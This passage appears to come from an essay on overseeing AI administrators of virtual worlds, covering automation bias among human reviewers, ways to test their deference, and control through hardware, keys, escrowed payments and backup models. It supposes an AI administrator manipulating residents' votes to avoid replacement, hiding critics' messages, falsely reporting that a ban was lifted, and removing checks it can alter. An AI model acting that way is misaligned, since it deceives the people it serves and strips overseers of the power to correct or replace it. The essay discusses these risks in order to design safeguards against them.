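All of this assumes that reviewers judge each case independently. Automation bias, a familiar problem in aviation and medicine, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who has six minutes per case and sees a confidence score of 0.97 has a strong incentive to agree with the AI.

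An operator can't tell from a low reversal rate whether its reviewers are deferring to the decisions they check. Lin took the two overturned decisions in four weeks as a sign that the Tribunal worked, and he may have been right. But staff who knew that 100 players had already convicted would also overturn very little if they were deferring to the crowd. Lin also didn't give the total number of cases. The verdicts came from people, so this isn't evidence of automation bias, but a low reversal rate would be just as ambiguous if a company reported that its staff rarely reversed its model.

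An operator could test whether reviewers defer to the model's verdict by mixing 100 rulings known to be wrong into the normal queue and showing them to two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the verdict. Suppose the group that sees the verdict upholds 60 of the wrong rulings and the other group upholds 20. Seeing the verdict would then account for 40 of the 60 errors, and the other 20 would be ordinary mistakes. No game company seems to have published a test like this.

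The obvious remedy is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the model's. Mixing in cases where the accused is known to be innocent would also help, since Lin's voters became harsher after seeing only bad behavior. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the model would repeat the mistake Riot made with Influence points.

An administrator that writes well is a harder problem, because it can argue for its own rulings. A model can argue soundly for either side of a close case, so even an honest, careful reviewer could reach the wrong decision after reading only the administrator's side. The administrator should therefore not choose the evidence or write the case summary. A model from another company could argue for the resident, although two persuasive arguments might just confuse the reviewer.

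Persuasion by an AI administrator is more dangerous when residents are voting on whether to replace it. The administrator could tell each resident whatever is most likely to win her vote, for example that a new model would take away her land. If it also moderates the chat, it can hold back messages from its critics. Residents would have to debate and vote somewhere the administrator doesn't control.

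### Who makes the administrator comply?

Residents can't overturn a decision if the AI administrator can ignore their override. For example, the server could report that a ban has been lifted while the matchmaking system still never places the player in a game. A rule that reversals take effect within a day helps only if someone independent of the administrator can check that it was followed and enforce it.

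When a company owns the servers, residents usually have to turn to a court, as b00lin did. An operator could make this quicker by signing a contract that lets a residents' association sue over ignored reversals, so that each player doesn't have to prove her own case. If the administrator had no owner, residents would have nobody to sue and would have to control it through the things it needs to run.

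Control of the hardware is the most powerful of these. An independent hosting company could agree to switch off the servers if an auditor confirmed that the administrator was defying its residents. But doing so to get one person's account restored would shut down the world for every resident, so the administrator could reasonably expect residents never to use the power over a single ban, or even a hundred.

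Control of cryptographic keys allows smaller steps. An outside body that runs the login system can readmit a wrongly banned player, but it can't stop the administrator from shutting her in an empty room once she is inside. Keys can also control which model runs. The servers could be set to load a new model only if three of five keyholders have signed it, with the keys divided among the operator, the residents and an auditor. The check has to be in hardware that the administrator can't alter, because otherwise the administrator could remove it. Three keyholders working together could block every update, including ones that fix wrongful bans.

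Withholding money is better suited to ordinary disputes, because the penalty can match the offence. Residents could pay their subscriptions to a trustee, who would pay the operator monthly, minus a fixed amount for each reversal the operator hasn't carried out. This wouldn't work against an owner rich enough to treat the loss as a running cost, or in a free game that depends on sales to a few big spenders.

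Replacing the model also requires a working alternative. Abiri describes how the US military's Central Command, by multiple accounts, kept using Anthropic's Claude after the government banned it in early 2026, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. A virtual world would have the same difficulty if its only game master also kept track of every character and quest. The operator could keep a second model ready and have it rule on a sample of real cases, so that residents could see how its rulings differ before they voted.

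The strongest protection would be a recent copy of the world, held by an outside custodian with the legal right to run it elsewhere. Residents could then leave a bad administrator without losing their homes and friends, which gives it less power over them even if they stay. This comes closer than an appeals process to meeting the standard of non-domination. The copy would have to include the world state, the code and any network that serves as the physics, and the owner would need to license all of it in advance. Few owners would agree to this unless residents refused to move in otherwise.
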